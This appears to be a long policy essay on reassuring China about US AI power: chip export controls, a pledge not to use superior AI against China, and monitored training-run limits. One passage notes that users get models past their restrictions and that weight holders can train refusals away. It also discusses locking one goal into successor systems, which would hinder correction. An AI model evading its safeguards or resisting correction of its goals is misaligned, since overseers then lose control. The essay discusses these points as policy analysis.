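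Lutnick and Kessler were probably speaking mainly to Congress and American voters, who want to know why the United States should sell its rival anything. "It keeps them dependent on us" is one of the best answers available, but also the one most likely to put Beijing off. Supporters of any future relaxation will face the same problem unless they can find an argument that works in both Washington and Beijing.

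The two relaxations form a rough natural experiment, since Washington offered a weak chip and then a strong one, and Beijing restricted imports of both. China's official language did not soften. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported that in June 2026, five months after the H200 rule, a Commerce Ministry spokeswoman said the United States had "repeatedly abused export controls" on the pretext of national security. She was responding to an American move to close loopholes, so Washington was tightening some rules while it loosened others.

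But the experiment can't show what Chinese leaders believed, because Beijing wants a domestic chip industry and would have reason to protect Huawei even if it fully trusted the United States. Chinese companies did buy the H200 when their government let them. The safest conclusion is that the concessions didn't change Chinese policy. They may have changed a few minds, though they were poorly suited to doing so.

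### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres outside China. A company in Beijing, for example, could rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model over the internet. These rentals supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to a think tank report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

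The rule applies to data centres worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites.

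BIS also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with a different exception (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

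An exemption for civilian use lets Chinese companies keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media platforms show their users. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* explains that the exemption does not cover any system that generates new content or includes a model able to do so. A Chinese retailer can rent a large cluster to recommend shoes, but its supplier would need a licence if the retailer also wanted a chatbot to answer questions about the shoes.

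The rule also affects chips that operators installed years ago. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, or they face future export restrictions. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority. It then issued the rule without waiting for Congress to act. The change reminded Beijing that American officials may later require licences for activities they now allow.

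BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to publish it. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Bessent had pushed the rule through. Bessent is also the senior American in the AI dialogue with China, so his Chinese counterparts were about to discuss shared risks with the head of a department that had helped write the latest restriction.

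China's Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure.

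Xi nevertheless gave Trump a rare airport welcome the next day. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, offers an explanation from Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis. She said Chinese officials attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration, which gave Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with the president. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, likewise told Global Times that domestic political pressure and rivalry between departments were driving American policy.

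These comments suggest that China does not interpret every American step as part of one plan for hegemony. If Beijing attributes a restriction to infighting, it may not become more certain that the United States seeks dominance. But Beijing will doubt that any American official can keep a promise to relax the rules, and it may treat a relaxation as one faction's temporary victory.

Trump's remarks on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200's, probably strengthened that doubt. He told Fox News from Shenzhen that he would allow China to buy Blackwells in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. His term ends in January 2029, so his successor might well make that decision. When a reporter asked on 29 November whether China should have access to Blackwell, Trump said no, according to Kommersant's *Трамп: Китай не должен иметь доступ к чипам Blackwell* (2026).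 The two answers are consistent if he meant "not yet". Even so, he was offering to sell China each chip only after Nvidia had a better one, which is a way of keeping the US ahead.

### What a credible narrowing would contain

To reassure China, narrower export controls would probably need a stated military purpose, a published technical threshold, a rule for updating that threshold and a legal barrier to widening them again.

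American officials already say that the controls protect national security, but that term can cover almost anything. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the controls, tells the government to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, but it also declares that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. A credible statement of purpose would rely only on military potential. BIS could name the military capabilities it wants to deny China, such as designing nuclear weapons or tracking submarines, and declare that Chinese commercial success is not a ground for refusing a licence. Chinese companies could then point to refusals that didn't fit the stated purpose. A government seeking dominance would dislike this more than one seeking security, because it would lose its excuse for holding back Chinese industry.

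The January rule already sets a public threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. But chips below it only qualify for case-by-case review, so officials can still refuse them for undisclosed reasons. Beijing would learn much more from the threshold if approval below it were automatic for civilian buyers. The rule would also have to limit the total computing power each buyer could acquire, because many weaker chips can do much of the work of fewer strong ones.

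Export limits need a rule for updating them because chips improve quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American chip has a TPP of 40,000, that this figure doubles every two years, and that BIS lets China buy chips up to 20,000. China could buy chips with half the performance of the best one today, but only a quarter in two years and an eighth in four, so the limit would become much stricter even if BIS never changed it. Trump's approach of releasing each generation when it becomes obsolete avoids this, but it leaves the timing to the president's judgment. BIS could instead promise to set the limit at half the performance of the best chip on general sale, or to review it every year against the list of military uses and publish its reasons.

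The United States has run an export limit that rose with the technology before. In the 1990s it controlled exports of fast computers to China and other countries with a published limit on theoretical operations per second. Between 1996 and 2002, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised that limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 million to 190,000 million, and from 1998 they had to explain each increase to Congress in advance. They raised it mainly because ordinary computers kept overtaking it, and reassurance had little to do with their decisions.

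The legal barrier to changing the rules is the weakest part of the present system. The 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual requirement for public notice and comment before they take effect, and shields them from most court challenges. BIS used this freedom to loosen the rules in January, and it could undo the change just as fast. Congress could require BIS to publish a finding of military need and wait perhaps six months before lowering a threshold, with an exception for war. It could also guarantee continued software updates for chips that Chinese buyers had already purchased under licence.

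Congress is moving to make the controls harder to narrow. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks had his AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and allow Congress to block licences for China. Its supporters have also pushed to keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that this and related bills would write the controls into law, so that a president could not trade them away in negotiations.

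The bills would make American policy steadier by writing into law what China cannot buy, which would stop a president from loosening the controls as a favour to Xi. But they do not guarantee what China can buy, so BIS could still tighten the controls before the next summit. If Congress added that guarantee, Beijing might gain a more dependable arrangement than any president could offer.

A later Congress can repeal any American law, so part of the barrier may have to come from China. Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths as part of the trade truce and could reimpose them if the United States tightened its chip rules. That threat may restrain Washington more than a waiting period would. But it did not prevent the November rule, and if Washington holds back because of Chinese threats, Beijing learns little about American intentions.

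### Would any loosening arm China?

American opponents of chip sales argue that narrowing the controls at all would be unsafe. Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in November that "we are arming China by selling these chips".

Several facts support him. American officials can test a chip before it is exported, but they can't see what it computes in a Chinese data centre. The buyer promises to screen its users, but Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the promise is least reliable for the uses that most concern Washington. A civilian company can also train a model that finds flaws in software and give a copy to the armed forces without the chips changing owner. The quantity of chips matters too, because if all 879,868 approved chips had been H200s, their combined TPP would have equalled that of roughly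 390,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwells, which Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China.

Some chips also reach China despite the existing controls. The Business Times reports that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwells. China could evade a narrower ban more easily than the current near-total one, because smugglers could hide banned chips among legal shipments.

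The strongest answer, according to The Business Times, is that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. That may be right about the economics, but like Lutnick's "addicted" remark, it fails as a defence of reassurance because the goal is to keep China from becoming self-sufficient.

Looser controls would help China in different ways than leaks do. China's armed forces need relatively few chips to run a program that sorts satellite images, and they can probably get those from Huawei or smugglers whatever Washington does. The controls have more effect on work that takes enormous numbers of chips, chiefly training the most advanced models and serving AI products to hundreds of millions of people. McCaul's argument is strongest for training, since an advanced model can have military as well as commercial uses, and a sensible narrowing would keep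 the restrictions on chips for that purpose. Denying China the chips to serve consumer products does much less for American security, and it does a lot to confirm that Washington wants to hold back the Chinese economy.

Even a careful narrowing of the controls would help the Chinese military somewhat, which by Yoder's argument is partly why it would reassure China. The United States would be accepting a small and uncertain military loss for a chance of Chinese restraint. That is a poor trade if China offers nothing, so it makes sense to proceed in stages. Washington could allow chip sales for one civilian use, ask to inspect the buyers, and go no further if China refused. American export officials have long visited some buyers in China, with China's Commerce Ministry arranging the visits, so such a request would not be new.

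BIS could start by extending the exemption for recommender systems to medical imaging, weather forecasting and other uses with a clear civilian purpose. It is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, nine days after the trade truce is due to expire.

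## A pledge not to use superior AI against China's survival

Even if the United States sold China more chips, China could still worry about what Washington would do if American companies pulled far ahead. Washington could address that worry with a declaratory limit, in this case a public promise not to use superior AI to threaten China's existence. No American president appears to have made that promise, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum instead promised a lasting AI advantage over every adversary.

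*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. The paper covers American rivals in general, but China is the obvious case. Patell and Guest start from the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which by their definition must extend "across all levers of power" and last indefinitely. Even a country with a much bigger economy and better drones would not meet this definition if a rival could still destroy its cities. It would also have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear.

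They think it is far from clear that AI could give anyone such an advantage. But they worry that a rival may come to believe it could, and may attack American AI projects before the United States gains that advantage. The worst outcome for the rival, which they call "trampling", is that Washington uses the advantage to end the rival's existence as an independent state.

Restraint here means deciding not to trample rivals even with AI that would make it easy. The United States could keep such a pledge while building the most powerful AI it can and using its lead to outsell Chinese companies, win tariff disputes and, presumably, help defend Taiwan. China could therefore lose a great deal even if the United States kept its word.

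A promise by the government would matter even though companies are building these systems, because the government buys from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Chinese observers also tend to assume close ties between American companies and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. Patell and Guest answer another objection, that Washington owes its rivals no favours. They argue that the pledge would serve the United States itself, because a war with China would be ruinous even if America won. They note that at some points in the Cold War Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this made them less useful for winning a nuclear war.

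### The power shift and the type shift

A promise about the use of a future lead is harder to believe than a promise about present conduct. The first obstacle is the power shift, because the lead could dwarf any penalty the United States can attach to the promise today. Suppose Washington agreed to forfeit $1.5 trillion, about 5% of a $30 trillion economy, if it broke its word. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be about 0.5% and would do little to deter a government that wanted to dominate China. Yoder's argument about rising states implies that past good behaviour loses its value as evidence in the same way.

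The second obstacle is that a state can shift type, from seeking security to seeking dominance. Models of signalling usually assume that a state's type is fixed, but governments change. A president who means the promise may lose the next election, or may find that power changes what he wants. A rival may especially expect power to change him, since no government has ever held an advantage of this kind and so there is no example of one declining to use it.

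### How large the penalty has to be

In their appendices, Patell and Guest model this as a game between two states. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a penalty, m, that it will incur if it breaks its pledge. China then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If China waits, the United States obtains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V_D to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the United States uses it, China loses V_B, which is larger than c.

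An aggressive government keeps the pledge only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as the gain, V_D. Suppose V_D is 100 and the penalty, in lost alliances and reputation, is 30. An aggressive government would then gain a net 70 by breaking the pledge and nothing by keeping it. China can work this out, so the pledge gives it no protection. If the penalty were 100 or more, even an aggressive government would do at least as well by keeping the pledge.

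With a penalty that large, both kinds of government make the pledge and keep it, so Beijing no longer needs to know which kind it faces, though it still can't tell. In the earlier examples, reassurance depended on Beijing changing its mind about American intentions. A large enough penalty would protect China even if Beijing still believed the worst about those intentions.

The pledge could expose an aggressive government only under unusual conditions. That government would have to prefer fighting China now to holding an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it expected China to catch up. If war means a loss of 40, the loss from letting China catch up would have to be at least 40 and the penalty at least 140. An aggressive Washington would then reveal itself by refusing the pledge, but the result would be the war the pledge was meant to prevent.

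Spending money in advance does not reassure China in this model. A restrained government would pay up to 40 to avoid a war that costs 40. An aggressive one would pay up to 140, because avoiding the war also lets it collect the 100 from dominating China. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. The usual advice that expensive gestures are more convincing fails here because the aggressive government gains more from being believed. Installments that Washington must pay later whatever it does fail for the same reason. But a deposit that Washington recovers only by keeping its word works like the penalty, and it has to be just as large.

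It is hard to see where a penalty of that size would come from. Patell and Guest are a little more hopeful than Yoder about punishment by voters and allies, citing a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found reputation can make assurances credible. But they doubt that reputation is enough, because allies punish a state by withholding future cooperation, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need it.

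Let p be the chance of a type shift, in which a restrained US government turns aggressive before it obtains the advantage. China refrains from war only if p ≤ c ÷ V_B, where c is its loss from war and V_B is its loss from being trampled. If those losses are 40 and 500, the limit is 8%, so a 10% chance that the next election brings in an aggressive president would be too high.

This second condition matters only if the penalty is too small. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter one that became aggressive later, unless the later government wanted dominance more than anyone had expected. But nobody knows how to arrange a penalty that large, so China would have to worry about both conditions.

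### Diplomacy and limits built into AI systems

Because no available measure meets these conditions alone, Patell and Guest propose combining several, starting with diplomacy. Regular talks would keep giving Beijing evidence about what American officials want. Each new group of officials could renew the pledge, which would help a little with the type shift. A Chinese diplomat who had heard the same assurance from three administrations would have some reason to expect it from the fourth. Americans could also emphasise uses of AI that would benefit China, such as curing diseases.

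However, a pledge is easy to make even if it is insincere, so it may not reassure China. Washington might not find out that it had failed until too late, because a government preparing a preventive attack has good reason to look reassured.

AI developers could also train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. They could write this principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave and that developers train it to follow. A model that followed the principle would refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government. Chinese researchers could read the published specification and test the public version of the model against it.

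China could not test the version the Pentagon uses. Users regularly get models to do things that developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train its refusals away. The armed forces may also reject a developer's limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly over autonomous weapons (Foreign Policy, 2026). "Sovereignty" is also a poor word for an agreement with Beijing, which regards American arms for Taiwan as violating China's sovereignty. No administration is likely to accept a model that refuses to help defend Taiwan.

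A limit on AI systems that nobody could evade would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to carry out a threat that another state fears. It would not rely on penalties for breaking the pledge, because it would remove the choice to break it. The limit could make AI systems unable to design a weapon that would disarm China, or make them refuse to design one even if the president asked.

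Four difficulties stand in the way:

- Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Dangerous abilities may also come with general ability, so developers would have to remove them on purpose.
- China would need proof about the American systems it knew of, and also proof that there were no others. The second would probably mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.
- A harmless-looking system could help scientists invent something that engineers then turned into a weapon, with no further help from AI.
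- A system that kept to the guarantee might help build a successor that did not.

For the last of these, the paper suggests that each system should help build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. This could be dangerous, because engineers need to be able to correct a powerful system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this arrangement would deliberately make one goal very hard to change. The same technique could also lock in bad principles.

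Some researchers also want to build limits into the machines that run AI. These mechanisms, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, could prevent a system from gaining specified abilities. Beijing was suspicious in 2025 when members of Congress wanted tracking built into chips sold to China. It might be less suspicious of controls that the United States installed in its own data centres, since these would restrict American power. But the technology may take several years to develop, and it would not prevent harmless-looking research from later yielding a weapon.

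### Officials, secret programmes and war powers

A president could appoint defence officials with long records of caution about the use of force. Beijing studies such appointments, so it would notice at least the senior ones, but it might know little about the officials who oversee secret weapons. The president can also dismiss any of these appointees, and a cautious official may become less cautious once the United States is much stronger.

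Written rules for the government's own use of AI could outlast individual officials. Patell and Guest suggest limiting who may use models without the sovereignty safeguards, auditing every removal of a safeguard and changing the specification only through a public process. A government that wanted to misuse a model would then have to break or rewrite its own rules, and somebody might object. But the government gives up little by adopting such rules, and a new administration can drop them, as Trump's did when it revoked Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Patell and Guest also suggest funding research on making models follow their specifications, but concede that this would reveal little, because every government wants models that follow instructions.

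The weapons that would frighten China most would probably be in special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. If a programme is "waived", the defence secretary can leave information about it out of reports to Congress and share it with only a few members and staff of the defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest propose that the United States bar waived status for weapons developed with AI, declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and give the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee these programmes, a role in the diplomacy.

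The bar on waivers is the best of these three proposals. A government planning a surprise attack would want as few people as possible to know about the weapon, so wider reporting would burden it more than a government that wanted the weapon as a deterrent. China would see the new rule but not the reports. It might also ask why Washington suddenly needed a rule for secret AI weapons and conclude that the United States was about to have some. The paper acknowledges this risk and says that rewriting the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to rule out first strikes carries a similar one. It uses "first strike" to mean any attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

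The last nearer-term measure is to give Congress more say over the first use of force. Under the Constitution, Congress must approve a formal war, but presidents have long ordered smaller attacks without its approval. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. Administrations have found ways around it. Obama's lawyers said the 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and Trump's said the 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. In 2025 Trump's administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

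If a president had to win a public vote before striking first, China would get some warning. That would ruin an attack that depended on surprise but would barely constrain a government that never meant to launch one. By Kydd's standard, requiring a vote is therefore one of the better signals on the list. A private consultation with a few leaders of Congress would be a much weaker signal.

A war powers law might also fail to cover an attack by AI. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action is a larger gap. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees before it starts, but may tell only eight leaders of Congress or delay notice and explain why afterwards. Patell and Guest would replace the vague deadline for late notice, "in a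 timely fashion", with a fixed one, and would also inform the armed services and foreign affairs committees. Congress has not passed any of the broader war powers bills they cite. Many of its members are also at least as hostile to China as the president, so Beijing could not count on them to vote against a war.

### Escrow, active shields and automatic penalties

If these measures were not enough, the United States could in principle accept stronger ones. Patell and Guest describe three, but they say it seems very unlikely that Washington would agree to any of them today and far from obvious that it should.

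In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Money works badly because an aggressive government would wait until the third party had repaid the last instalment, then attack. AI chips might work better, because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and use them over the internet. For example, it could keep a third of its chips in Switzerland, and the Swiss could destroy them if the United States attacked China.

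Beijing could see a building full of chips on foreign soil, unlike a paragraph in a directive, and the loss of those chips would be real. But an aggressive US government would still have the other two-thirds of its chips. It might also seize the chips in Switzerland at the start of the attack, although it would then have to surprise both Switzerland and China. A deposit large enough to deter it might be far too large for Congress to approve. Washington also spent much of 2026 tightening its control over chips abroad, and it would have to reverse that policy.

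Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s, are weapons that can work only in defence. For example, an interceptor might stay locked until its sensors detected an attack. The United States already puts locks on nuclear weapons, but these stop individuals from using the weapons without authority, and the government can still open them. Active shields would reassure China only if it were confident that the lock was genuine, that nobody could remove it, and that the rest of the American arsenal was too small for a first strike.

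Both sides would also have reason to fool the sensors. The United States could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while China could hide a real one to keep them locked. A geographical limit is simpler, because it depends only on the missile's location. Engineers could design a missile that disabled itself on crossing the Chinese coast. That would be a strong signal, but the Pentagon would probably refuse, since it may want to hit missile launchers on the mainland in a war over Taiwan.

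With automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger damage to the United States' own assets. The paper's example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres. The paper's precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint by one party would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

The Iran nuclear deal gives little reason to think automatic penalties would work. The United States left the deal in 2018 and faced no automatic penalty. When European governments used the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, China and Russia refused to recognise the result. A switch with no human override would have the opposite problem, because a false alarm or forged evidence could shut down American defences in the middle of a crisis. The United States could also build new data centres without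 the switch.

Patell and Guest note in a footnote that a cruder version may already exist. In 2024, U.S. agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into U.S. critical infrastructure. China might itself use such access to cut the power. It would trust that threat more than any switch Washington installed, but the United States is trying hard to remove the hackers' access.

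### Assuring Beijing about Communist Party rule

Chinese leaders could accept that the United States would never attack China and still fear that it would use AI to bring down their government. A year before Patell and Guest's paper, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) proposed that Washington reassure Beijing that it "does not mean to destabilize their authority". Brundage and Werner argue that China would then have more room to take precautions with its own AI.

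They also describe what Beijing might do if it came to see American AI as a threat to Party rule. It might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, attack chokepoints in the chip supply chain or merge its AI companies into one national champion. It could also cut corners on safety and build a 5 or 10 gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. In April 2025 they thought Beijing did not see AI this way "quite yet".

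American officials have given the bare assurance before. Blinken gave it in his May 2022 speech on China, and Biden gave it in Lima, according to the Chinese account. But Beijing also has reason to doubt it. Former American officials told Reuters in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media to turn opinion against the government. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later American aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew him.

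AI makes the assurance more important, because a system that can write persuasively to millions of people would make such campaigns much cheaper. It also makes the assurance harder to define. A Chinese student who asks an American chatbot about the Tiananmen Square killings may get an honest answer. Beijing could call that subversion even if the US government had no part in it, and an American promise to prevent such answers would amount to censorship on China's behalf.

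A narrower promise would be more practical. The United States could promise not to use AI in covert operations meant to change who governs China, and Congress could require the president to report any exception to the full intelligence committees. The promise would not cover journalism, public criticism or commercial chatbots. China could not check compliance directly, since covert operations are secret, but an official who objected to one could cite the law.

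Brundage and Werner think Trump may find this pledge easier to make than other presidents would, because he cares less about promoting liberal government abroad. That may be true, but the pledge would then depend on one man's outlook. A successor who cared more about democracy in China could withdraw it and feel justified.

### Other meanings of restraint at RAND and CSIS

Patell and Guest cite shorter pieces on restraint that researchers at two American policy institutes, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published early in 2026. The researchers use "restraint" to mean different policies, and China would learn different things from each policy.

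In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, as an alternative to threats of sabotage. A pledge not to use superior AI against China's survival limits what the leader does with its AI, whereas Mazarr's limits what either country does to stop the other from leading. The two pledges would reinforce each other, because China would have less reason to attack American data centres if it trusted the first, and the United States would have less reason to fear giving the first if China made the second.

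Mazarr adds that Washington should use new AI capabilities sparingly, to avoid the impression that it means to subjugate others. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and would add confidence-building measures. His strategy depends mainly on resilience. The United States would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, harden its computer networks and keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.

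In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should aim to survive the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, whichever country develops it first. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. This could prevent a war even if China believed nothing Washington said, because an attack on American AI would look unlikely to succeed. It would not reassure China about what came afterwards, because China couldn't stop a well-protected American AI programme if it turned out to be a bid for dominance.

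CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, describes restraint as an entire foreign policy. The United States would fight fewer wars abroad, put economic growth ahead of military power and accept a world with several centres of AI. It would not consider China's AI ambitions an existential threat, so it could use less punitive trade measures. Beijing would welcome that. But the policy also calls for heavy American investment in chips, data and energy, and for replacing some soldiers with AI-enabled machines, so it might extend the American lead even while reducing disputes.

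A reputation for restraint makes an assurance more believable, but CSIS describes Trump's first year back in office as one of overseas raids and threats to seize land. If a president with that record promised never to misuse overwhelming power, Beijing could trust him only if it believed he would be more careful when he was stronger.

### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that none of their proposals would fully reassure a China that was certain the United States would become dominant and trample it. But they argue that China is not certain. It may doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will gain one first, or that Washington would use it to destroy China. If so, partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war.

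The arithmetic supports them up to a point. With the same made-up losses as before, 40 for war and 500 for being trampled, China attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 8%. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it and a 60% chance that Washington would then trample China. Multiplied together, these give a 9% chance of being trampled, so China would attack. Measures that lowered the last figure from 60% to 50% would reduce the overall chance to 7.5%, and China would wait. If China were sure that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would gain it, the same measures would have to lower the last figure from 60% to 8%.

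China has good reasons to doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic test beforehand, and the rival could use decoys to make the task harder. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle warheads in. Fearon points out that North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is already fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

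Fearon's argument depends on the rival having forces that can survive an attack. China's arsenal is growing but is still much smaller than America's. By his reasoning, Beijing could get much of the protection an American pledge would offer by building more submarines and launchers, without having to trust anyone. Fearon warns that AI could speed up nuclear arms racing in this way. The Pentagon would then cite the new launchers as a reason to build more itself.

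The evidence on Chinese beliefs is thin, but most of it suggests that China does not fear an imminent, decisive American lead. Mazarr writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, the think tank where Guest works, says that scepticism about large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, appears more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. He also stresses that what leaders believe matters more for peace than what is technically true, so China could still attack even if Fearon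 is right.

Beijing's doubts may not last. If AI keeps improving and China raises the first figure in the example from 30% to 60%, the total doubles to 15% even after the American measures. Washington would then have to lower the chance that it would trample China to about 27%. The pledge would therefore have to become more convincing as American power grew, just when the power shift and the type shift would weaken it most. Patell and Guest's easier case may therefore describe the present better than the years they designed the pledge for.

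The pledge could weaken China's doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, because a government that promises not to use such an advantage seems to expect to have one. If the pledge raised China's estimate that such an advantage is possible from 30% to 40%, and lowered its estimate that the United States would use it against China's survival from 60% to 50%, the combined probability would rise from 9% to 10% with China's other estimates unchanged, and the pledge would have made war more likely. Washington could reduce this risk with a broader promise, such as never to strike first at China's nuclear forces by any means, which would cover the same danger without suggesting that it expects a decisive AI advantage.

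On the other hand, the model overstates the appeal of war because it assumes that a preventive attack would succeed. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of necessary targets without nuclear weapons. If China thought an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, its limit would double from 8% to 16%, and it might not attack even without a pledge.

China would need to be much more confident to slow down its own AI programme than to decide against war. If it only decides against war, it can still race as fast as possible, steal American research and build more missiles. By the earlier formula, if China would lose 20 times as much from holding back in vain as it could gain from mutual restraint, it should hold back only if it puts the chance of disaster below about 5%. At 7.5%, it would neither attack nor slow down. Slowing down would also make the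 United States more likely to develop superior AI first, so the risk would rise as soon as China acted on the reassurance.

Patell and Guest add that China may expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case the pledge has to hold only until China catches up. But American chip controls are meant to delay that. Each year they add to the lead is another year Beijing would have to rely on the pledge, which a different president may inherit every four years.

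## Limits on AI development that both sides could check

China needs less trust to accept a limit that binds both countries than to rely on a unilateral American pledge, provided it can check American compliance. If it catches the United States cheating, it can drop the limit and try to catch up. A unilateral pledge offers no such remedy, because China might be too weak to respond by the time Washington broke it.

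How much this helps depends on how reliably China would catch cheating in time. If, to use made-up values, China gains 10 from mutual restraint and loses 200 from restraining itself alone, the earlier formula, L ÷ (G + L), implies that it must be 95% confident that the United States will show restraint before it does the same. If monitoring catches cheating early 90% of the time, and early warning cuts China's loss to 5, its average loss when the United States cheats is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 200), or 24.5, and the confidence it needs falls to 71%. If monitoring caught 99% of cheating early, China would need only 41%.

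Even if the United States sought dominance, it might comply with the limits if it expected China to detect violations, just as it would if the penalty for breaking a pledge were large enough.

### Declared and monitored training runs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines one such limit in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks. The limit would apply to training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new AI model. In his reference case, the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above an agreed amount of computation. They would ban any run above that amount that was undeclared or that the other side could not monitor.

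Both countries could still train models as powerful as they liked, but not in secret. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. It is meant to give each government warning, so that neither has to mobilise in an emergency because the other has suddenly produced a model far ahead of its own.

Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records under national law. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If they didn't match, the secretariat could request managed access, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access.

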